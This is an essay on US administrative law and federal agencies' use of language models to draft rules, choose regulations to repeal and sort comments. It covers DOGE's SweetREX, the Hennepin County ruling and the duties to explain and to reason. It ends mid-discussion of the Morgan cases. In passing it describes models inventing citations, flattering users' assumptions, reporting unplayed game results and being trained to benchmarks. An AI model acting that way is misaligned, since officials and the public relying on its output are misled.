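# Language Models and the Legal Duties of Government Agencies to Give Reasons and Stay Consistent

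## What agencies owe the public, and what they now use language models for

Administrative law governs how government agencies use the powers a legislature gives them. In the United States, its central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets the steps federal agencies follow when they make rules and decisions, and the terms on which courts review the results. Federal agencies have begun to use large language models, programs that write text in response to instructions, for work the APA governs. They are using or planning to use them to draft regulations, choose which regulations to repeal, and read public comments on proposals.

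### What agencies produce, and how courts check it

Agencies act on the public in three main ways. A rule, also called a regulation, binds everyone it covers, much as a statute does. A decision in an individual case settles the position of one person or company, for example by granting a disability benefit or refusing a licence. Guidance explains the law or announces how the agency intends to act, but does not itself have the force of law. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a rule when it requires all airlines to inspect a certain part every 500 flights. It decides an individual case when it suspends one airline's certificate for skipping the inspections. It issues guidance when it publishes a circular describing an inspection method it will accept.

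A US agency normally begins a rule by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews the more significant proposals before publication. Anyone may then send comments, usually over a month or two, and the agency must consider them and answer the significant ones. The final rule consists of the regulatory text, which goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and binds the public, and a preamble, which gives the agency's reasons and its answers to the comments. The preamble is often many times longer than the regulatory text. An agency can sometimes skip the proposal by publishing a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone files an adverse comment. Federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin,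 Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026).

A person or company harmed by a rule can challenge it in court. The agency then files the administrative record, the materials its decision-makers directly or indirectly considered, and the court generally decides the case on that record without a trial. Under the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test, judges leave the choice of policy to the agency but examine whether it considered the factors Congress made relevant and whether its explanation links the evidence to its choice. If the agency fails the test, the court usually sets the rule aside and sends the matter back to the agency, which may try again with better reasons.

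The duty of explanation requires an agency to state the real grounds for its action when it acts, because its officials are unelected and use power delegated by Congress, and nobody can check how they use it without knowing those grounds. The duty of consistency requires an agency to treat like cases alike and to acknowledge and justify its changes of position, because people plan around what agencies have told them, and because officials who could vary their answers at will could also play favourites. The rulemaking procedure also implies that an agency may not impose binding obligations through guidance, since it would then avoid the comments and the preamble.

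### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it on a very large body of text. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using sample answers and ratings of answers. To respond to an instruction, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Many current models produce intermediate working in the same way before the answer.

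The selection usually involves chance. Suppose an FAA official has a model draft the inspection rule and leaves the interval open. When the draft reaches the number, the model might give 500 flights a probability of 0.6, 1,000 flights 0.3 and 300 flights 0.1. The software picks at random according to those probabilities, so ten identical requests would yield, on average, six drafts with 500, three with 1,000 and one with 300. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. When *T* is one half, it squares them, which raises the probability of 500 flights to about 0.78 and lowers that of 300 flights to about 0.02. At zero, by convention, it always takes the most likely token.

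A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, though. The company that runs the model may replace it with a newer version, or two officials may phrase the same request differently. Even with the same version and the same words, small rounding differences in how servers process requests can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. If that changes a number, the text that follows will build on the new number, so one run can produce a fluent justification for 500 flights and the next an equally fluent one for 1,000.

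The same mechanism explains hallucination, in which a model presents false content as fact. Training makes a model good at producing likely text, which is often but not always true. Scholarly citations follow a familiar format of surnames, title, journal and year, so a model can produce one even when it has no matching study to draw on. Developers have made this rarer, partly by connecting models to search tools and document collections, but readers still can't tell a fabricated reference from a real one without looking it up.

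In August 2026, a federal court encountered what looked like AI-generated citations in funding notices from the Department of Health and Human Services. The notices required recipients of teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy" and supported the idea with seven footnotes. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs checked each footnote and swore that two of the cited articles did not exist and that three had never appeared in the journals named. Judge Christopher Cooper called references of this kind "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Vohnoutka's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that the ruling halted the new grant conditions. Cooper was inferring from the look of the errors, and his phrase does not establish who or what wrote the notices.

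### The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules

The most explicit known plan to have a language model write new rules comes from the Department of Transportation, whose regulations cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica described the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records, meeting notes and interviews with six staff members. In December 2025, more than 100 employees, including division heads and senior attorneys, attended a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. A staff member noticed that the document seemed to lack the legally binding part, the regulatory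 text.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a leadership meeting the following month that he wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years. He thought the target was feasible because Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes. The notes also quote him as saying "We want good enough" about quality, and adding "We're flooding the zone."

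One staff member remembered the presenter at the December demonstration dismissing most of what goes into the department's preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could supply. This remark bears more directly on the duty of explanation, because courts look to the preamble for the agency's reasons. A court that treats it as the record of official reasoning has good reason to care who writes it, even if a department that regards it as filler does not.

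Three attendees said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations because staff would catch them. One employee got the impression that a rule writer's job would be to proofread the model's output. The department now has fewer people to do that. Federal data cited by ProPublica show that its workforce has shrunk by almost 4,000 from the 57,000 it had when Trump returned to office, with more than 100 attorneys among the departures. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief artificial intelligence officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Other specialists ProPublica interviewed were more open to the idea, provided that rule writers used the model as a closely supervised research assistant and disclosed how they used it.

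It is unclear how far the plan has advanced. Zerzan called the department the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI, but two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be in the lead, and one attributed the claim to marketing. The only evidence of actual drafting concerns one FAA rule. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft the rule but had not yet published it. ProPublica did not identify the rule, so readers cannot tell from its account whether the rule has since been published. The department did not respond to requests for comment.

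### The DOGE plan and SweetREX

Repealing a regulation is also rulemaking, so an agency generally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons, just as it did when it adopted the regulation. The largest plan for using AI in federal rulemaking concerned repeals and came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk.

In slides dated July 1, 2025, DOGE staff set a goal of eliminating half of all federal regulations by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* excerpts the Washington Post's report on the slides. A program called the DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool was to analyse about 200,000 regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate about 100,000 of them, with the tool doing most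 of the work and staff providing some feedback. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* says that agencies had until September 1 to finish their own lists, which DOGE would then combine into a single "delete list". E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* quotes a White House spokesperson only as saying that the administration was exploring "all options".

Dobkin and colleagues counted 2,441 regulations issued in 2025. If all of them had been repeals, each would have had to remove about 41 existing regulations to reach 100,000. That is possible, because DOGE may have been counting individual sections, and one rule can repeal many sections at once. But at that scale, the plan depended on shortening both the search for regulations to repeal and the explanation of each repeal.

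DOGE staff also reported in slides that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The HUD claim has some independent support. Three HUD employees and documents that the Post obtained confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations there, perhaps more than 1,000, and suggested edits or deletions. The excerpt includes no independent support for the claim about the Bureau.

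DOGE also pitched a more complete product at HUD called SweetREX, named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. Skerry, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, says it was meant to identify regulations to eliminate, draft the notice of proposed rulemaking or the direct final rule, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. It was intended to carry out Trump's orders on deregulation, and agencies could decide how much human oversight to apply. *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet the Lever carried in Jacobin, describes a tool set up to find rules that were costly for private companies, held back business innovation or classified people by race. Officials also planned to have it write new federal statutes.

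FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reconstructs the procedure from the HUD presentation, which the advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom of information requests. The program would review all of HUD's regulations and recommend whether to keep, delete or partly delete each one. Attorneys would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. The instructions told staff to treat elimination as "the default case" and to enter any objections, with reasons, in a spreadsheet. The drafting stage is similar, according to slides from HUD (2026). Staff enter clause numbers and describe the wording they want, the software drafts the documents using their comments and edits, and staff then review and edit the result. DOGE promised that staff would save a lot of time, including on the review of comments.

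It is unclear whether HUD ever used SweetREX. Skerry notes that the tool was still in development when officials discussed it on a video call in August 2025. DOGE had claimed its 1,083 decisions at HUD a month earlier, so that work may have involved a different tool or an early version. Democracy Forward holds another HUD record about an analysis that had picked out sections for complete or partial elimination. The record attributes the analysis only to "the system", but the group infers from the terms of its records request that AI was involved. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that an AI tool helped HUD staff look for regulations to cut. No documented case links a model's recommendation to a repeal that HUD published.

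### Public comments and other uses

The evidence that agencies use AI to analyse public comments comes from their own statements. A single proposal can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and agencies were already using older forms of AI to categorise them before the current administration took office. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) digest of Bloomberg reporting, describes two current systems. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation, according to its AI use plans, uses "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps on its own, to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) appears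 to be at an earlier stage. Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* reports that the agency has said it will use AI to help review comments.

Sorting comments is in most respects a more modest task than drafting a rule, but it affects whether an agency meets its legal duty to respond to significant comments. Because rulemaking is not a vote, the agency needs to know what commenters argued as well as how many are opposed. The FAA may have to respond to one engineer's letter about metal fatigue but not to 10,000 identical postcards. If the software files the letter under "opposed" and nobody reads it, the rule's preamble will lack a response that the law requires.

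Dooling and Ascher also describe uses closer to policy. The Small Business Administration used a language model to identify regulations that affect small businesses, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is encouraging the use of AI to study grid policy. Agencies have also used models in individual decisions, including the termination of humanities grants in 2025, and have given the public chatbots that answer questions about the law.

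### Which published rules did a model draft?

The closest thing to an admission is in a final rule from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Dooling and Ascher report that the department implied it had used AI in some way and declined to disclose how, but it did not say that a model drafted the rule.

In the abstract of a forthcoming article, Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, regards it as an established fact that US agencies write regulations with AI, as of the end of September 2026. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She observes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and that readers can miss machine-written text. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because the agency misused AI would first have to find out which rules AI helped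 to write. Some of this opacity is old, since the public has never known which staff members worked on a given rule, or whether an outside interest supplied its wording. Courts tolerated that under the presumption of regularity, their working assumption that officials have done their jobs properly. Dooling thinks this assumption was reasonable while agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Contractors had already weakened it, and she argues that AI undermines it completely.

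Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with a rule, but she thinks people should make the policy decisions. Her argument does not show that machine-drafted rules are worse or unlawful. Dooling and Ascher leave open whether agencies are just using the latest technology to meet the old requirements more efficiently, or whether the new tools will lead to arbitrary policy and weaker political accountability. The answer depends on what each duty requires. A preamble can be accurate and complete whoever drafted it, but the finished text may not show whether officials weighed the evidence themselves when a duty requires it. For each duty, the question is whether an agency that relies on a language model can meet it, and how a court could tell.

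## What makes an explanation adequate, whoever wrote it

The Supreme Court set out the leading test of an agency's explanation in 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It repealed the order in 1981, before the order took effect. Carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and the agency thought so many owners would detach them that the rule might do little good. The Court faulted the agency for not discussing the obvious alternative of requiring airbags and for having too little evidence to support its doubts about the belts. The Court tested the repeal as it would have tested a new rule, so bulk repeals of the kind DOGE planned would have to pass the same test.

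The Court said an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or gives one too implausible to attribute to "a difference in view or the product of agency expertise". This list does not mention authorship, and a preamble written by a model could fail in any of these four ways.

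### How a model could commit each failure

Statutes often limit what an agency may consider. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets a national limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, at the level needed to protect public health. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when setting the limit. A model asked to justify an ozone limit could easily write that a stricter one would burden manufacturers, because it was trained on decades of articles and lobbying papers that argue about cost. A challenger could then use that sentence against the agency. To prevent this, staff can list the permitted factors in the model's instructions and have a lawyer match each reason in the draft to one of them. The lawyer will catch a forbidden reason that appears in the draft, but not one that influenced the choice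 of limit and was left out.

The second failure, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, is harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to assume, which researchers call sycophancy. If an official asks a model to justify repealing a rule, it may do so without mentioning that the rule could be amended instead. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, suggest a partial remedy. An agency is in a stronger position if the model proposes three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the agency picks one, than if the model proposes a single standard and the agency adopts it without further explanation. Models could also make this failure less common, since they can go through 100,000 comments and list every distinct objection, including the one in the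 engineer's letter that a tired reader might miss.

DOGE's work on the Department of Veterans Affairs health system shows how a narrow question can leave out much of a problem. Staff asked a language model which contracts did not directly support patient care, and treated those as candidates for cancellation. Coglianese points out in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* that the model read the contracts' wording but did not weigh the pros and cons of outsourcing each service. It apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. The DOGE employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone run it and act on its results.

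An explanation runs counter to the evidence when documents in the record contradict it. Suppose the FAA has tests in which cracks appear after 600 flights in one alloy and after 450 in another. A draft that cites only the first result makes an inspection every 500 flights look safe, though the second shows it is not. A model can make this mistake by misreading a table or missing a finding deep in a long report. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists difficulty with long, complex documents among the weaknesses that could get a model-written rule struck down. The agency can guard against such mistakes by having the model cite a page for every factual claim and having someone check those pages for contrary results.

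Outright implausibility is probably a model's least likely failure, because its training rewards likely text. The danger is that it will write passages that are plausible separately but inconsistent with each other. In a 300-page preamble, for example, the estimate of safety benefits might be based on inspections every 500 flights and the estimate of costs on inspections every 1,000. A court that noticed would have good reason to call the explanation irrational. Software can help find these inconsistencies because it can easily compare every figure in a document with every other, which is tedious for people.

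### Judging only the text and its support

All of these checks concern the finished explanation and the evidence behind it. Jones and Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the rule is, on its face, supported by evidence, responsive to significant comments and coherently explained. A court will set aside a rule that ignores key evidence or contradicts itself, whether or not a model helped to write it.

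This text-only view has three premises. The first is that the APA's requirements apply to the final rule and its record. Nothing in the statute forbids computational tools, and agencies already use modelling software to inform standards. The second is that the defects courts care about show up in the text or the record. The third is that courts have no more reason to examine how a sound text was produced than they had before AI. Jones and Ünel support the third with an unflattering account of ordinary rulemaking. Agencies essentially finish a rule before they invite comments, interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for litigation, and contractors often read and summarise the comments. AI increases the scale and speed of this already familiar delegation.

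The way courts apply *State Farm* supports the first premise well. The third is weaker. Judges may have accepted contractors because contractors did a limited part of the work, which gives little guidance about a tool that could do nearly all of it. Jones and Ünel are also predicting how judges will act, and someone could accept that prediction and still think the law requires more. They allow that a court might investigate if something outside the rule suggested overreliance on AI, and that a judge who already distrusted the agency's reasons might rule against it after learning that a model had supplied them.

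### The ozone standard

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, puts more weight on the support for a decision than on the text of the explanation. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone standard. It answered yes, and when he pressed for a number, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. He then considers whether the head of the EPA could lawfully cite that answer as the only basis for a new rule.

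He concludes that the EPA could not, even if the Clean Air Act did not require special procedures such as consulting an advisory committee. The agency would need a record showing that officials had reviewed the evidence on ozone's health effects, compared alternative limits, including the current one, and given reasons for their choice. Officials would have to estimate how much ozone people would breathe at 70, 65 and 60 parts per billion, use health studies to estimate the resulting illness, and explain how much remaining risk is acceptable and why.

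The number 60 is respectable, since the EPA's scientific advisers recommended a limit between 60 and 70 in 2014. But ChatGPT arrived at it by predicting words, without comparing the consequences of the options. Coglianese illustrates the difference with college football. Before the Rose Bowl started on New Year's Day 2026, Google's Gemini reported that Indiana had beaten Alabama. It also reported a Georgia victory in the Sugar Bowl before kickoff. Indiana went on to win and Georgia lost, but Gemini had no result to report in either case.

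An agency can sometimes justify relying on a model by measuring its track record. CDC staff, for example, can sort a thousand comments themselves and count the disagreements with their tool's results. Coglianese thinks that an agency may rely on a tool it can show outperforms people, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary. The second claim goes well beyond *State Farm*, where the Court faulted the agency's reasoning, not its choice of tools. The EPA can't measure a track record for the ozone limit, because it basically sets one national standard per pollutant. It has to validate the answer by doing the analysis, which Coglianese describes as some kind of regulatory impact analysis. Such analyses usually include costs, but after *Whitman* the EPA may publish its cost estimates and may not use them to choose the limit.

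Coglianese's argument fits a chatbot answering a question better than it fits the systems of late 2026. Many of these can run software and work through a task in steps, so a model could in principle run the exposure calculations for all three limits and put the results in the record. The EPA would then have forecasts that a court could examine like any others. Coglianese allows for this by limiting his claim to general-purpose tools "at the present time". He objects that the analysis is missing, so his objection would no longer apply if a model carried out a sound one.

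### A flawless preamble that no official wrote

Suppose a model drafts the FAA's entire inspection rule, which requires an inspection every 500 flights. Every study cited in the preamble exists and supports the point it is cited for. The preamble compares intervals of 300, 500 and 1,000 flights and answers the engineer's letter about metal fatigue. The head of the agency signs the rule without reading it. A challenger working only from the preamble and the record would find none of the four failures, so the rule should stand under the text-only view.

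The example is the hardest case for the premise that defects leave traces. A second request might have produced an equally sound preamble for 1,000 flights. A court could accept either interval, because under *State Farm* the agency chooses among reasonable options. But nobody at the agency made that choice here, and neither preamble would reveal that.

How much this matters depends on why courts defer to agencies. The unread preamble is good enough if courts defer because the explanation shows the result to be defensible, but if they defer because accountable officials have used their judgment, the rule has a defect that readers cannot see in its text. The wording of *State Farm* does not settle the question, because a judge could take "the product of agency expertise" to describe any explanation that an expert might have given, or only one that an expert did give. Ascher sees reasonable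 but untested arguments that an agency may not rubber-stamp a model's output and must independently confirm that the reasoning is comprehensive, cogent and reliable. Those arguments would apply here even though the text is flawless, because nobody at the FAA confirmed the reasoning.

In practice, the head of the FAA cannot know that the preamble is flawless without reading it or having someone else check it. So even an agency that fully accepts the text-only view has a strong reason to check what it signs.

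### Hennepin County v. HHS

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funding notices for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which began in 2010, show what can happen when such checks fail. Crosscheck explains that the law assigns 75% of the program's money to Tier 1, which repeats programs that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and 25% to Tier 2, which develops and tests new approaches. In June 2026, HHS cancelled 53 grants and published two notices for new ones. The notices emphasised abstinence and required grantees in both tiers to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health.

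Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued on July 14. HHS replied that the plaintiffs were contesting award decisions it had not yet made and that they lacked standing to challenge the new conditions (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*). Judge Cooper ruled on August 19.

Of the seven articles HHS cited for body literacy, two seemed to be invented and three had not been published in the journals named. Kate Talmor, the lawyer who checked them, found that those three had real authors, who had published work with similar titles elsewhere. Even the real articles did not support what HHS had written. HHS cited one article, about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, on how adolescents make sexual decisions. It cited another, a review of family planning methods based on fertility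 awareness, for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two citations.

Cooper had several other reasons for ruling against HHS. The department had conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", so it was hard to see how any such program could have the proof of effectiveness that Tier 1 requires. For Tier 2, he wrote that HHS had given "no explanation whatsoever" for making every grantee adopt the same focus (Pennacchia, *Mean Judge Won't Let RFK Jr. Use Fake, AI-Generated 'Studies'*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* (2026) quotes his finding that, on evidence HHS had not rebutted, programs teaching only abstinence are generally ineffective. These are recognisable *State Farm* problems: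 a condition at odds with what Congress intended, a choice without reasons, and a policy contrary to the evidence. Cooper also thought that HHS had repackaged changes that another judge had already struck down after a 2025 lawsuit (South Seattle Emerald, *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, 2026).

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which stops HHS from using the new conditions while the case continues. Cooper found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, but he wrote only that the "preliminary record suggests" that HHS broke the law, and he could still decide otherwise on a fuller record. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because that claim probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The dispute has since moved on to new awards. By October, Hennepin County was alleging that HHS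 had illegally given program funds to a contractor linked to Trump, with unusual haste and out of public view (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

Some of the coverage makes stronger claims about AI than the judge did. Pennacchia writes that AI "clearly" hallucinated the studies, and the headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) implies that the court gave an order about AI. Cooper only inferred AI use from how the citations looked. The inference is reasonable, since a program that predicts likely text could be expected to produce real authors with nearly correct titles in the wrong journals. But a careless person working from memory could make some of the same mistakes. Cooper did not need to decide whether AI was used, because an article that does not exist cannot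 support a policy, whoever cited it. To that extent, the ruling fits the text-only view.

Doubtful citations had already appeared in other HHS documents. According to Techdirt, the department's "MAHA Report" on American health, released in May 2025, cited studies that readers could not find and misdescribed others. Many people suspected that AI had been used there too. The next month, a report to Congress defending changes to COVID vaccine recommendations relied on unpublished studies and on others that did not support the department's claims. People misdescribed real studies long before language models existed, and doing so can damage an explanation as much as inventing a study.

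### When a false citation is harmless

A false citation does not automatically invalidate a rule. Under the APA, courts must take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", so they overlook mistakes that made no difference. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the challenger normally has to show that an error was harmful.

Whether a made-up citation did harm depends on how much the agency relied on it. If the FAA cites nine real studies showing that cracks form after 600 flights, and a tenth that does not exist, a court can ignore the tenth. If the invented study is the only evidence for the inspection interval, nothing supports the rule. The case is harder if the FAA has two weak studies that are real and a strong one that is not. The weak studies might justify inspections every 500 flights, but the agency might have chosen differently if it had known they were all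 it had. Courts are reluctant to make that choice for an agency and often send the matter back. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court recognised the tension between this practice and the harmless-error rule, and returned the case to the lower court to reconsider the question. A judge can also leave a rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation.

Several false citations are worse than one, even if each is minor. A judge who learns that five of seven references are bad has reason to doubt the parts of the document that nobody has checked. If a false citation appears in a proposed rule, commenters lose the chance to examine the agency's evidence. If a commenter points out the mistake and the agency repeats it in the final rule, the agency has also failed to answer a significant comment.

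In *Hennepin County*, the conditions would probably have failed even if HHS had removed all seven footnotes, because it would still have lacked proof for Tier 1 and reasons for Tier 2. The false citations still damaged the department's case, since they appeared where it most needed evidence.

### How accurate is model-written analysis now?

Jones and Ünel, Coglianese and Ascher all mention errors that models make, and some of their examples come from systems that are now about a year old. Invented references are among the easier errors to prevent today, since a separate program can look up each article and flag any it cannot find. Errors of judgment are harder to prevent. The research group Epoch AI has tested for them by giving models its own staff's work.

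In October 2026, Epoch reported how six models did on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate what models can do, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

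Epoch's results for newer models, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, appeared in November. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a preamble nobody needs to check.

Of the tasks in the October round, drafting a short research article is the closest to writing a preamble, since both require weighing evidence and explaining a conclusion. But Epoch's tasks come from a research organisation, and its results don't measure what share of preambles would survive in court.

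Length makes the standard harder to meet. Suppose a preamble contains 200 factual claims, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, and on average two will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance that all 200 are right rises to about 82%. Human drafters also make mistakes, and courts would overlook most errors of this kind as harmless. But a single error in the claim that justifies the 500-flight interval could lose the case, so staff should check that claim first.

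## Who has to do the deliberating

An agency gives reasons when it publishes a preamble, and it reasons when its staff weigh the evidence and objections and reach a conclusion because of them. Before language models, agencies usually did both, since somebody had to work through the engineer's letter about metal fatigue to write a competent answer. A model can now write that answer without anyone at the FAA opening the letter. On the text-only view, this makes no difference if the answer is sound. Other lawyers think the APA also requires the reasoning, though they disagree about how much human work it requires.

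### Dooling's argument about ghostwriting

Dooling (2025) takes the most demanding position, arguing in *Ghostwriting the Government* that ghostwriting can violate a government decision-maker's duty to reason. She defines "ghostwriting" as preparing material that someone else will issue under their own name. The term covers lobbyists who draft bills, contractors who draft rules and clerks who draft judges' opinions, as well as AI.

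The argument starts from the claim that some officials have such a duty. In a shorter essay on the same theme, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling compares legislators, judges and regulators. She found that regulators have the strongest legal obligation to put their reasons in writing, because of the APA and the case law around it. She had expected it to be judges, but they often write opinions without being legally required to.

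Someone who holds the text-only view can accept that an agency must write down its reasons without accepting that the agency must do the reasoning. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the group Governing for Impact, argue that the agency must do both. They point out that the APA lets an agency adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and that *State Farm* requires it to "examine the relevant data" as well as explain itself. Someone has to do this considering and examining before a preamble can truthfully report it. Ascher and Lewis infer that Congress expected agencies to reason through policy problems, so an agency that rubber-stamps a course of action chosen by a model has abdicated its duties. They offer this as a plausible reading of the APA and describe their analysis as provisional.

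Dooling also argues that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Judges sometimes find that their first view of a case "doesn't write", meaning that trying to write it down exposes a problem. Similarly, an FAA official might feel sure that inspections every 500 flights are enough until it is time to write the paragraph on the alloy that cracked after 450. An official who is handed that paragraph already written can easily miss the problem.

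She concludes that officials who have a duty to give reasons may not hand the writing to stakeholders, contractors or machines. She applies this even when officials edit an outsider's draft, because busy editors are tempted to accept its framing of the problem. She does not expect Cabinet secretaries to write rules themselves, since she regards a rule as the work of the whole agency.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about writing, which is also its easiest claim to dispute. Writing often exposes mistakes, but engineers also find them by calculating how fast a crack grows, and lawyers by arguing with a colleague. Officials who did not write a paragraph may therefore still have done the thinking behind it. The abstract of Dooling's article says that ghostwriting *can* violate the duty, but her essay makes the stronger claim that officials may not outsource the writing at all.

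The weaker version is easier to defend. FAA engineers have reasoned if they compare intervals of 300, 500 and 1,000 flights, choose one, and give a model two pages of reasons to turn into a preamble, even if the model writes the final sentences. Engineers who ask the model for a rule and only correct its punctuation haven't done that reasoning.

### What a human in the loop does

Developers and agencies often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the software produces. DOGE promised this too, but Dooling notes that its slides allowed for only 7% of the human involvement the work would otherwise take, with lawyers spending 30 minutes on each proposed rule and each final rule. She objects that this arrangement reduces people to checking decisions instead of making them, although rulemaking involves a long series of value judgments, such as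 how much risk of a failed part to accept in order to ground fewer aircraft.

How an agency organises the review can also influence the result. HUD's guide for reviewers, in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told staff to select "AGREE" if they accepted the software's finding that no statute required a section. Staff who wanted to keep such a section had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, while those who wanted to delete a section that the software would have kept had to write only about one. Staff were to call for a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort". They made every decision themselves, but deleting a section usually took the least effort.

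The problem extends beyond rulemaking to decisions in individual cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes software that recommends a result by matching the case to similar past cases, and a language model that writes the reasons. Overworked officials would find it very easy to approve such recommendations without thought.

Rubber-stamping on this scale may never happen. Ascher and Lewis quote DOGE's former general counsel, who said that after agencies have used every available AI tool, they still need lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work." Ascher and Lewis accept that such work would change their analysis, but they do not say how much would be enough.

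### Staff drafts and the *Morgan* cases

One reply is that officials have always signed what other people wrote. The essay *Law Clerks* (2020) calls it close to an "open secret" that American law clerks often draft their judges' opinions. That practice remains controversial, but the work of presidential speechwriters and congressional staff is much less so. Courts do not set aside rules because the head of the agency left the drafting to staff. If a signature is enough to adopt a draft written by staff, it is not obvious why a draft written by a model should be different.

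The leading cases on this question come from a dispute over the fees of brokers who bought and sold livestock at stockyards. A 1921 statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set these fees, but only after a "full hearing". In 1933, the Secretary lowered the maximum fees at the Kansas City yards. The brokers brought fifty suits, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his employees.

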